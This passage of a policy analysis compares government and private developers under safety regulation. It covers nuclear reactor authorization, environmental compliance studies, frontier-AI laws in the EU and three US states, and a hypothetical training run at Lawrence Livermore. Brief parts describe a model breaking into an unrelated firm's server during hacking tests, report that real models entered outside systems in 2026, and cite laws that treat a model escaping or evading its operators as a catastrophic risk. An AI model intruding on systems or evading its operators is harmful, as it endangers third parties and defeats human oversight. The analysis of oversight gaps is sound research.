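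It matters whether an applicant relies on DOE's data or on its judgement. If a test reactor has run for a year and its operators have measured the fuel temperature, ignoring those measurements would be wasteful, because a change of regulator doesn't make them less accurate. But an authorization also contains decisions about which accidents to consider and how much margin is enough, and DOE made those decisions under its shortened orders and a presidential deadline. If NRC staff accept those decisions without redoing the work, nobody outside the department that promoted the reactor will have checked them.

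The rule could also discourage improvements. Orrick advises companies to limit design changes after DOE's approval, because they will have to justify each important difference to the NRC. A company that finds a safer design during testing could decide against it to avoid the extra review.

The NRC issued guidance for these applications on 23 November, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), and the rule is too new to have produced a licence. Deep Fission's plan to turn its test reactor into a commercial plant would be a difficult test of the arrangement, because the reactor would already be a mile underground when the NRC ruled on the licence. Any changes the NRC required would cost far more than they would have before construction.

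## Whether public bodies break rules more often than private ones

DOE's record can't show how much government ownership matters, because no private company runs a comparable nuclear complex. Compliance with environmental law is a better test, because public and private hospitals, power plants and water utilities do much the same work under the same rules, and there are thousands of them to compare.

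### Why agencies struggle to coerce each other

The political scientist James Q. Wilson and his co-author Patricia Rachal took up the problem in 1977 in *Can the government regulate itself?*. They asked what happens when a policy works only if one government agency changes the behaviour of another, and they were pessimistic. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, summarises their argument as four obstacles:

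- **Money.** The government can threaten to withhold Medicare payments from a private hospital. The threat means nothing to a veterans' hospital, which Congress funds separately.
- **Competing goals.** The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, but its mission was to supply cheap power to poor people. The Boston Housing Authority defended its violations of the housing code by pointing to its duty to keep rents low.
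- **Control.** A regulator can go to court against a company or end its contract, but it doesn't control another agency's budget, staff or structure.
- **Independence.** An agency under pressure can find allies elsewhere in government, and most constitutional scholars of the time thought that courts could not settle disputes between agencies.

Allies in Congress can help public bodies avoid rules. The TVA lost a series of administrative and court battles over its Tellico Dam in Tennessee, but Congress then exempted the dam. In 1999, Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, angry about an environmental penalty against an Army base in his state, added a clause to a spending bill that stopped the Defense Department from paying such penalties without specific approval from Congress (Davies and Probst, *Regulating Government*, 2001).

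Companies also have allies in Congress. Koppell's main objection, though, is that Wilson and Rachal's examples were all public bodies. Without private ones for comparison, they could have shown only that regulation is hard. Koppell also doubts that threatening to cut off a private hospital's money is very useful, since doing so would hurt its patients. In a pilot study, Koppell coded published cases and found no dramatic differences between the regulation of public and private bodies, although the courts' role and the culture of the relationship between regulator and regulated seemed to differ. The coding was subjective and the sample tiny, so this is weak evidence either way.

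### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made the comparison that Wilson and Rachal had not, using EPA records on two laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. About 89 percent were public.

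A raw comparison could be misleading, for example if public hospitals tend to be in poorer places. Konisky and Teodoro therefore adjusted for the state, the year, and the county's racial make-up, poverty, income and unemployment. For the air facilities, they also adjusted for size, type, and the previous year's inspections, penalties and violations. For the utilities, they adjusted for water source, whether the utility bought its water from a wholesaler, population served, system age, and earlier violations and enforcement.

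| Outcome | Difference at public facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any noncompliance during the year | About 1 percentage point more, or 9% above average | Yes |
| Air: high-priority violation during the year | About 1 percentage point more, or 20% above average | Yes |
| Water: health violations per year | 0.02 more, or 14% above average | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations per year | 0.18 more, or 29% above average | Yes |
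| Air: any sanction for a violation | Almost none | No |
| Air: a fine for a violation | 5 percentage points less likely, or about a fifth | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The second row is the most relevant to safety. A high-priority violator is a facility that fails, often persistently, to meet its core duties under the Clean Air Act, usually pollution limits. The coefficient for public ownership in the statistical model is 0.25, which means that public ownership multiplies the odds of being such a violator by e^0.25, or about 1.28.

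If 50 of 1,000 private facilities are high-priority violators, close to the sample average of just over 5 percent, the odds are 50 to 950. Multiplying those odds by 1.28 gives 64 to 950, or about 63 violators among 1,000 otherwise similar public facilities. Allowing for statistical error, the number could plausibly be between 56 and 72.

Thirteen extra violators per thousand is a real difference, but ownership is a poor guide to which facilities will break the rules. By comparison, a facility that was a high-priority violator one year was about 37 percentage points more likely than others to be one the next year. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the analysis to every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still had slightly more violations, but the gap could have been due to chance. They attribute this to combining very different facilities, which is plausible. The clear result for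 air pollution therefore comes from only two industries.

### The political cost of obeying

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by comparing the consequences of obeying and disobeying the rules. A new filter costs a public and a private utility the same, but the public manager also has to persuade elected officials to raise rates or find the money elsewhere. A company can often pass the cost on to its customers.

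Breaking the rules, on the other hand, has milder consequences for a public manager. A company that breaks the law may be fined and lose customers and shareholders. A public agency has less to fear from competitors, and Konisky and Teodoro expect it to win more of its appeals to courts and legislatures. The regulator knows this and may also depend on the agency's services, so it has less reason to start a dispute it could lose.

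This explanation is sensible, but their data cannot confirm it. The EPA's records show who broke the rules and what happened next, but not why a manager put off buying a filter. Konisky and Teodoro call for case studies of how regulators make these decisions. Konisky also warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

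### The opposite result for missed water tests

Other studies of drinking water disagree about whether public or private systems break more rules. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in a 2008 analysis that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro think the analysis's numbers broadly agree with their own once they account for the different methods. Davies and Probst, using EPA data for the 1998 fiscal year, found that 13 percent of private community water systems were in significant noncompliance, compared with 10 percent of those owned by local governments. They thought the public systems did better mainly because those systems were larger and had more money and expertise.

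*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) is the largest of these studies. It covers more than 300,000 water systems, including campgrounds and restaurants with their own supply, from 1988 to 2017. It separates health violations, such as too much arsenic in the water, from monitoring violations, such as failing to take or report a sample on time.

Among water systems that serve residents all year, public ones had about 10 more health violations per 1,000 systems each year than similar private ones, but about 100 fewer monitoring violations. Fu and colleagues suspect that some private operators skip a test when they think the water will fail it. Many private systems that missed a required sample never sent it in later. Skipping a test is also less likely to lead to a formal order than failing one, since states issued such orders for about 9 percent of contamination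 violations but only 4 percent of monitoring violations.

If that suspicion is right, private systems have fewer recorded health violations partly because they look for fewer. Fu and colleagues do not think their results show that public water is less safe. Local conditions also matter, since about two-thirds of the gap in health violations in their full set of systems disappeared when they compared systems in the same municipality and year.

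The difference in system size probably explains the conflict with Konisky and Teodoro over monitoring. Konisky and Teodoro left out utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, while most of the systems in the 2020 study are tiny. Fu and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for large public systems (serving more than 50,000 people). Among year-round residential systems, adding that effect (+0.279) to the general one (−0.104) gives about 0.18 more monitoring violations a year at large public systems than at large private ones, which is almost exactly Konisky and Teodoro's figure. However, the data include fewer than 200 large private systems, and the separate effect was no longer significant across all systems when Fu and colleagues compared systems within the same municipality.

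All the water studies may also have misclassified some public systems as private, and vice versa. GAO found that the EPA does not verify or correct the ownership information in its drinking water database.

### Weaker punishment

The evidence that regulators punish public bodies less is weaker than the evidence that public bodies break more rules. In Konisky and Teodoro's results, only the gap in fines is statistically significant. They argue that the gap in formal enforcement against water utilities also counts, because their data cover nearly every case. But differences can arise by chance even in a complete record, which is why they ran significance tests.

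Earlier research cited by Davies and Probst found that courts also imposed lower civil penalties on government-owned violators. Davies and Probst suggest that federal officials may be lenient towards other agencies because they identify with them. Few had worked in the private sector, and in several interviews officials referred to another agency as "we" or "us".

Fewer fines can also be good policy. When a town's water utility is fined, the people who drink the water pay, and an order to repair the plant may help them more. For air pollution, public violators were about as likely as private ones to receive some kind of sanction, which makes the difference in fines less worrying than if regulators were also ignoring the violations.

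### Little evidence of fewer inspections

Nothing in these studies shows that inspectors visit public facilities less often. Davies and Probst studied sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. In fiscal year 1998, governments owned just under 13 percent of these sites, and their sites received 14 percent of the inspections. Government sites also made up about 12 percent of those with the most serious class of violation, so there was no sign that they complied less well.

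Konisky and Teodoro did not test whether inspectors treated public facilities differently. They used past inspections only as a control, and their theory assumes that the regulator knows about every violation. However, they got similar results with some simpler models that allow for undetected air violations.

An outside regulator had the right to inspect all these facilities, so the lack of a gap between public and private ones in hazardous waste inspections doesn't show how well an agency inspects itself. DOE mostly inspects its own sites for nuclear safety.

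### Federal facilities

Federal facilities are the closest match to a national AI project, but there is much less evidence about them. In Konisky and Teodoro's study, federal facilities had more violations than private ones under both laws, but the sample contained only 15 federal power plants, 49 federal hospitals and 73 federal water utilities. The results for penalties were mixed.

Davies and Probst give larger numbers for the Clean Water Act, though they are old. The percentages below come from dividing their counts of facilities in "significant noncompliance" during at least one quarter of fiscal year 1998 by the number of facilities with permits.

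| Owner | Major facilities in significant noncompliance | Minor facilities in significant noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | 47 of 119 (39%) | 166 of 940 (18%) |
| State | 7 of 20 (35%) | 307 of 1,420 (22%) |
| Local | 1,383 of 4,085 (34%) | 4,142 of 15,847 (26%) |
| Private | 703 of 2,459 (29%) | 4,682 of 44,529 (11%) |

Federal facilities did worse than private ones in both groups. The counts aren't adjusted for what each facility did. Nearly all the major local facilities were sewage plants, for example, while a private facility might be a factory. "Significant noncompliance" also includes failing to file a report, so the table doesn't show who polluted most.

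Federal cleanup was slower too. By June 1999, workers had finished building cleanup systems at 10 percent of the federal sites on the EPA's list of the most contaminated places, compared with 47 percent of the private ones. Davies and Probst caution that the federal sites, which include Hanford and other nuclear weapons plants, may have been harder to clean.

Federal behaviour may have been improving, though. An EPA official told Davies and Probst that the Defense Department and DOE had mostly stopped denying that the hazardous waste law applied to them.

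### How far the results apply to AI

The environmental evidence gives some reason to expect a government AI developer to break rules more often than a similar company. We can't use it to estimate how much more often, because a frontier training project would differ from a town's water utility in several ways.

A water manager may break a rule because the town council won't pay for new equipment. A national AI project could have billions of dollars, so money would be much less of a problem. But its managers might be short of time, particularly if a president had set a deadline, as one did for the reactor pilots.

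Most of the public bodies in these studies were local, and their regulators were state or federal. A federal AI developer would more likely be regulated by another federal agency that answers to the same president, so the obstacles Wilson and Rachal describe would probably be greater than when the regulated body is a town.

The EPA can set a limit for arsenic in water, and a laboratory can test whether a supply meets it. There is no equally settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on judgement and on what the developer tells it. That would give a politically powerful developer more room to argue with the regulator, though companies would have that room too.

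Konisky and Teodoro assume that companies can recover the cost of compliance, either because their competitors face the same rules or because they are monopolies that can raise prices. An AI company racing a foreign rival that faces no such rules might be unable to recover that cost, which would give it more reason to cut corners than a private water company has.

The studies also count thousands of mostly minor violations, whereas the main worry with frontier AI is a rare and very serious failure. A 20 percent difference in high-priority air violations doesn't imply the same difference in the chance of a catastrophe.

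The finding about missed water tests may apply better to AI, since it doesn't depend on what the facility makes. Any developer, public or private, has a reason to skip a dangerous-capability test if a bad result would hurt it more than the penalty for skipping the test.

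## Which AI laws reach a government developer

American environmental laws apply to both public and private facilities, so researchers could compare how well each complied. AI laws differ in whether they cover government developers. The EU AI Act covers public bodies that release a general-purpose model, while the New York and Illinois laws apply to "nongovernmental" developers, and California's law leaves open whether government developers are covered. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* points out that the US federal government doesn't regulate anyone's development of frontier models.

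### Public bodies under the EU AI Act

Under the *EU AI Act* (2024), a company or a "public authority, agency or other body" is a provider if it develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop one, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A ministry that hired a company to train a model and released it under the ministry's name would therefore be the provider, even if it gave the model away.

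The Act also covers providers outside the EU. It exempts foreign public authorities only for certain police and judicial cooperation with EU countries. Its definitions don't exclude DOE or the Swiss universities behind Apertus. Whichever of Arcee or DOE offers Genesis-Science-1 in Europe under its own name would have the provider's duties.

The EU AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties: to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which removes that exemption. The provider must then also test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. All of these rules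 apply equally to public providers. Apertus, trained with roughly 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the systemic-risk threshold.

The definition of release gives public developers more room to argue that the law does not cover them. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Under EU guidance on product law, non-profit bodies can act commercially, depending on the circumstances. A ministry that ran a free AI service for businesses would probably be acting commercially, but a university that shared a model with a few other researchers could reasonably say that it was not.

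A developer that never releases its model may have no duties under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act's definition of these models leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another clause excludes research and testing before release. These exclusions could cover a government or a company that trains a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP and keeps it in a laboratory.

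The Act's preamble partly closes this gap. A model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception is a purely internal use that isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. So a tax authority that used its own model to decide people's cases would have to comply, but a laboratory that used one to design new alloys probably would not.

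### The military and research exclusions

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, and Recital 24 confirms that it applies to public and private entities alike, so it covers a defence company working for an army as well as the army itself.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a defence ministry gave a model to its soldiers and also sold it to hospitals, only the military use would be outside the Act. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. This is unlikely to matter much, since a model that stays inside a defence ministry never reaches the market.

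National security is harder to separate from ordinary public security, such as policing. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, warns that this will cause legal uncertainty and that a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have reason to call a borderline project national security.

Nobody has to approve that description in advance. The Act doesn't require a time limit, a report to a parliament or a finding that compliance would harm security. In this respect it resembles the Atomic Energy Act's exclusion of whole classes of reactors more than the one-year presidential exemptions in American waste law.

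Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a national laboratory trained for its own scientists would fit this exclusion well, but an open-weight model fits poorly because anyone can download it and use it for something else.

This exclusion makes sense for most research, which uses small models and would gain little from more paperwork. But it has no upper limit on compute or capability. A frontier model that helped scientists design viruses could qualify as a pure research model and still be one of the most dangerous models in the world. Private laboratories can use the exclusion too, but state laboratories are more likely to qualify because they more often do research without planning a product.

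### Enforcement and the Commission's two roles

The basic duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A public laboratory may have little or no turnover, so its maximum fine would be about €15 million. That is small next to the cost of a frontier training run, and an order to withdraw the model would be a heavier penalty. For breaches of the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems, each EU country decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The Act gives countries no such choice over the Commission's fines on model providers, so a government can't protect its laboratory from those fines by national law.

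A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. But under the Act this role covers AI *systems*, while the Commission supervises general-purpose *models*. If the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released a large model, the Commission would apparently be supervising itself. No EU institution has trained a frontier model, so this gap hasn't mattered yet.

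The Commission's funding of AI development is a more immediate conflict. The Commission represents the EU on the board of EuroHPC, the partnership that buys Europe's public supercomputers and runs "AI factories" where companies and researchers can train models. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for much larger sites. It also helps pay for OpenEuroLLM, a project by universities, companies and computing centres to build open European language models.

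The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models. The office has units for safety and compliance, but also units that promote AI research and innovation. Suppose an EU-funded model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developers wanted to release it before they had finished testing it for systemic risk. The officials deciding whether to delay the release would work alongside colleagues who had promised that the project would succeed.

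This is a promoter-regulator conflict, though a milder one than the Atomic Energy Commission's. The European Commission doesn't run the laboratories or employ the developers, and most of the models it supervises come from private companies, many of them American. A company can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change it. Courts are less help if the European Commission is too lenient, because a company that isn't fined has no reason to sue.

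### The word "person" in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). Under these similar laws, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

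Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on the risks from models they use internally. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control.

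California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to a "person" but never defines the word. In the Fernald case, the US Supreme Court refused to read "person" as including the United States, and California's courts usually assume that general words in a law exclude the state if including it would interfere with its sovereign powers. A California state agency that trained a frontier model would therefore have a good argument that SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

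The University of California's position is less clear. It is a public body, but it has some independence under the state constitution and its revenue is far above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no exemption for academic institutions. The law includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the university, if the state funds it. If researchers used CalCompute for a training run above 10^26 operations, a court might have to decide whether the university was a "person" under the law.

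New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "person" with a list of companies, partnerships and similar bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything before it is nongovernmental too, so a state or federal agency is outside the law.

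New York's safety law for frontier developers adds two exemptions. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt while they do academic research on AI models. Empire AI, a state-funded consortium that runs a supercomputer for New York's universities, is exempt whatever it does. Empire AI is far from the frontier, so its exemption is harmless for now, but the exemption has no compute limit or end date that would force the legislature to revisit it if Empire AI approached the frontier.

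The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same "nongovernmental" definition, and its main duties begin in 2028. The bill that became this law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and lacked New York's exemption for universities. A private university in Chicago would therefore have duties that Columbia, in New York, would not have, but a state university in Illinois could argue that it was governmental.

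In California, frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must still publish basic facts about a model they release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. Like a small private company, a public research institute funded by grants might count as a frontier developer and still face no fine for ignoring its duties, although an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could sue. New York and Illinois give smaller developers similar duties.

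These laws could also disappear. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, Pillsbury reports. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* described a House draft that would suspend some state AI laws. States kept legislating anyway, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that month.

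### What would be left at a national laboratory

The three states host several of DOE's laboratories: Lawrence Livermore and Berkeley in California, Brookhaven in New York, and Argonne in Illinois. If DOE trained a frontier model with its own employees, the state laws would not apply to DOE. They either exclude federal agencies or don't mention them, and regardless of what they say, a state can't regulate the federal government without Congress's consent.

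Most of the laboratories' staff work for contractors, though, and the contractors look much more like a "person" under the laws. A limited liability company runs Livermore, and another, owned by the University of Chicago, runs Argonne. DOE reimburses each company for more than $500 million in costs a year. Those reimbursements may not count as revenue, but the laws also count the revenue of a parent organisation such as the University of Chicago. As the laws are written, a contractor that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations at either laboratory would probably be a large frontier developer.

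California's law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. This exception lets DOE remove much of the law's reach over its laboratories, because DOE's instructions bind them through such contracts. If DOE's contract for Livermore barred the laboratory from publishing its safety plans or telling the state about incidents, the state law would not apply on those points. DOE could add these terms without an act of Congress and without showing that publication was dangerous. Similarly, the private reactor projects of 2025 avoided the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by signing contracts with DOE.

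The clause would not excuse a developer from filing incident reports if its contract had no terms on them. New York's law has no equivalent clause. It bars large developers from developing or running a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. If New York tried to stop Brookhaven's contractor from doing federal work until it had filed, the contractor would probably win under the federal government's immunity from state control.

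All three laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A laboratory that used its model to design nuclear weapons for the government would therefore not have to treat that work as a catastrophic risk. Theft of the model, or the model evading its operators, is harder to describe as lawful federal activity, so a contractor's safety plan would still have those risks to cover.

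Where the laws apply, a developer can black out parts of its published documents to protect national security. It has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. This is a better compromise than a blanket exemption because the developer still has to write the plan.

Genesis-Science-1 would probably be outside all three laws anyway, because its estimated training compute is only about a thirtieth of the states' threshold.

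### Federal rules for sharing models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing frontier models to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with their security measures and test results. This duty applied to "companies", while DOE was assigned to build tools for testing whether models could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reports.

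President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a frontier model (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The agencies had until 1 August to design it (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

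Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, will run classified benchmarks. The order has no compute threshold. The NSA's director decides which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

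The order also says that it creates no power to require a licence or advance permission for an AI model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A company can refuse to take part. The order gives the NSA no power to stop a release, even if it finds something alarming during the 30 days.

An arrangement for developers to share models with the government makes little sense when the developer is the government. The president could order DOE to send its models to the NSA, and DOE would have to obey, whereas this order doesn't let him require that of a company. But the review would still be inside the executive branch. If the Defense Department trained the model, the NSA would be checking the work of its own parent department.

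The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is in a slightly better position because it belongs to neither DOE nor the military. It tests major companies' models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These tests also depend on voluntary agreements, and CAISI has no legal power to make a company or another department give it access to a model.

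### Federal rules for using AI

The binding federal rules are about how agencies use AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the current rules in an April 2025 memorandum. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using noncompliant systems.

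These rules would apply to DOE if it let a model control safety equipment, whether a company or a DOE laboratory had built the model, but they wouldn't apply to the training run. A model that could design a pathogen becomes "high-impact" only when an agency uses it for a kind of decision or action the rules cover. The memorandum places no direct duties on private developers, so in this one area a civilian agency has more rules to follow than a company.

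However, the agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to review each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. That is more than DOE had to do for some of its nuclear exemptions. But this is still self-regulation, because the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. If a project had a presidential deadline, the officer could call almost any delay an unacceptable impediment.

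The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, which include systems for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information. A classified model at Los Alamos would fall outside the rules even if its safety problems were unrelated to the classified information.

In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework meant to govern national security uses. The framework banned some uses, such as removing human control over the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It set minimum safeguards for other risky uses, but an agency's own chief AI officer could waive them. Trump later revoked the 2023 Biden executive order that led to the memorandum and told officials to review everything done under it, but he did not cancel the memorandum by name.

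The Defense Department has since moved towards fewer internal checks. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up a board that can waive the department's own requirements when they slow an AI project, unless a law imposes them. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use, but it applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose model that hasn't been built into one.

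Congress has imposed a little more. Its defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to set up a team to develop a common method for assessing the AI models it uses. The new board can't waive this requirement, because it is in law, but the team is part of the department whose models it will assess.

### China's rule for models not offered to the public

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A state laboratory or a company such as Huawei could therefore train a frontier model for internal use without registering it under these rules.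 The Communist Party and the state have other ways to control both, but not through published safety rules that an outsider could check.

### The laws compared

The table applies to models above each law's compute threshold, if the law has one. "Contractor" means a company or university that runs a federal laboratory.

| Instrument | Private developer | Civilian state developer | Military developer |
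|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Covered if it places the model on the EU market | Covered on the same terms, but more likely to qualify for the research exclusion or to argue that a release wasn't commercial | Excluded if the use is exclusively military or for national security |
| California SB 53 | Covered, with fines only above $500 million in revenue | Federal agencies outside, state bodies unclear, contractors probably covered unless a federal contract conflicts | Federal agencies outside, contractors as for civilian work, lawful federal activity not a catastrophic risk |
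| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered, with fines mainly for large developers | Government bodies, Empire AI and academic research at the state's universities outside, contractors covered on paper | Government bodies outside, contractors covered on paper |
| Illinois law, main duties from 2028 | Covered, with fines mainly for large developers | Government bodies outside, contractors covered on paper | Government bodies outside, contractors covered on paper |
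| June 2026 executive order | May share models with the government before release | No duty to submit a model | No duty to submit a model |
| Budget office memorandum, 2025 | No direct duties | Covered for high-impact uses but not for training, with waivers by the agency | National security systems excluded |
| National security AI memorandum, 2024 | No general duty to submit to testing | Covered for national security uses, with waivers by the agency | Covered, with waivers by the agency, though later policy favours speed |
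| 2023 reporting duty, revoked January 2025 | Had to report large training runs | Not clearly covered, since the duty was for "companies" | Not clearly covered, since the duty was for "companies" |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Covered if it offers a service to the public | Covered if it offers a service to the public | Outside unless it offers a service to the public |

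## A training run at a national laboratory compared with one at a company

Suppose Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, near San Francisco, trains a general-purpose AI model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A large AI company in San Francisco trains an identical model. Both have a deadline, because the president has promised the laboratory's model by a certain date and the company wants to beat a rival's release. Two-thirds of the way through training, staff at each place test their model's hacking skills, and the model breaks into an unrelated firm's server, though nobody is hurt.

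DOE has not announced a training run this large, but the break-in is realistic because models from four companies entered real outside systems during tests in 2026. Putting both projects in California keeps state law the same, so the main difference is who owns them.

### The decision to train

The company's chief executive and board would decide whether to start the training run. Investors could refuse to fund it, but the company would not need a safety regulator's permission. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the company to publish a risk plan but doesn't require the state to approve it. An executive who cancelled the run would give up revenue and might be replaced by someone more willing to proceed.

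Livermore would need many more people to agree to the run. Its El Capitan supercomputer has about 44,000 AMD processors, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in AI training. If a run of 2 × 10^26 operations used the whole machine at 40 percent of that speed, it would take 2 × 10^26 ÷ (44,000 × 10^15 × 0.4), or about 11 million seconds, which is a little over four months.

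NNSA mainly uses El Capitan for nuclear weapons work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes the laboratories' simulations of weapons effects and other phenomena as unmatched elsewhere. To train a frontier model on El Capitan, NNSA would have to give up months of these simulations, and Congress would have to fund the project. Either could stop the run before it began, but they would mostly be judging whether the model was worth the machine time. A laboratory director who refused on safety grounds would be defying NNSA, which decides how much of the annual fee goes to the contractor that runs the laboratory.

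### Security

Livermore is better prepared for spies than an AI company is. It has armed guards, staff with security clearances, and classified networks with no connection to the internet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a developer could probably stop organised cybercriminals or a disloyal employee.

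Companies have had two years to improve since then, but SB 53 still sets no minimum security standard. A large developer only has to describe how it protects its unreleased weights (the model's parameters) and then do what it described. It has to report a theft of those weights to California only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, so it would not have to report that a foreign agent had quietly copied the model.

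A security officer at either place could ask for the model to be disconnected, and the officer's superiors could say no. At Livermore, DOE's security inspectors might support the officer, but they work for the same department.

The laboratory's classified network would probably have prevented the break-in. The rest of the example assumes that Livermore had copied the model to an unclassified machine for the test, because it planned to release the model to scientists. Unclassified systems are less secure, and in July 2025 hackers got into some of NNSA's through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software.

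### Testing

The company's own safety team would test the model first and could recommend a pause. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, would probably get access to it too. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often remove safeguards so testers can see everything a model can do, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

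If CAISI found the model's hacking ability alarming, it could warn the company but not halt the training, and the public might never hear about the warning. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out President Trump's June 2026 order on AI.

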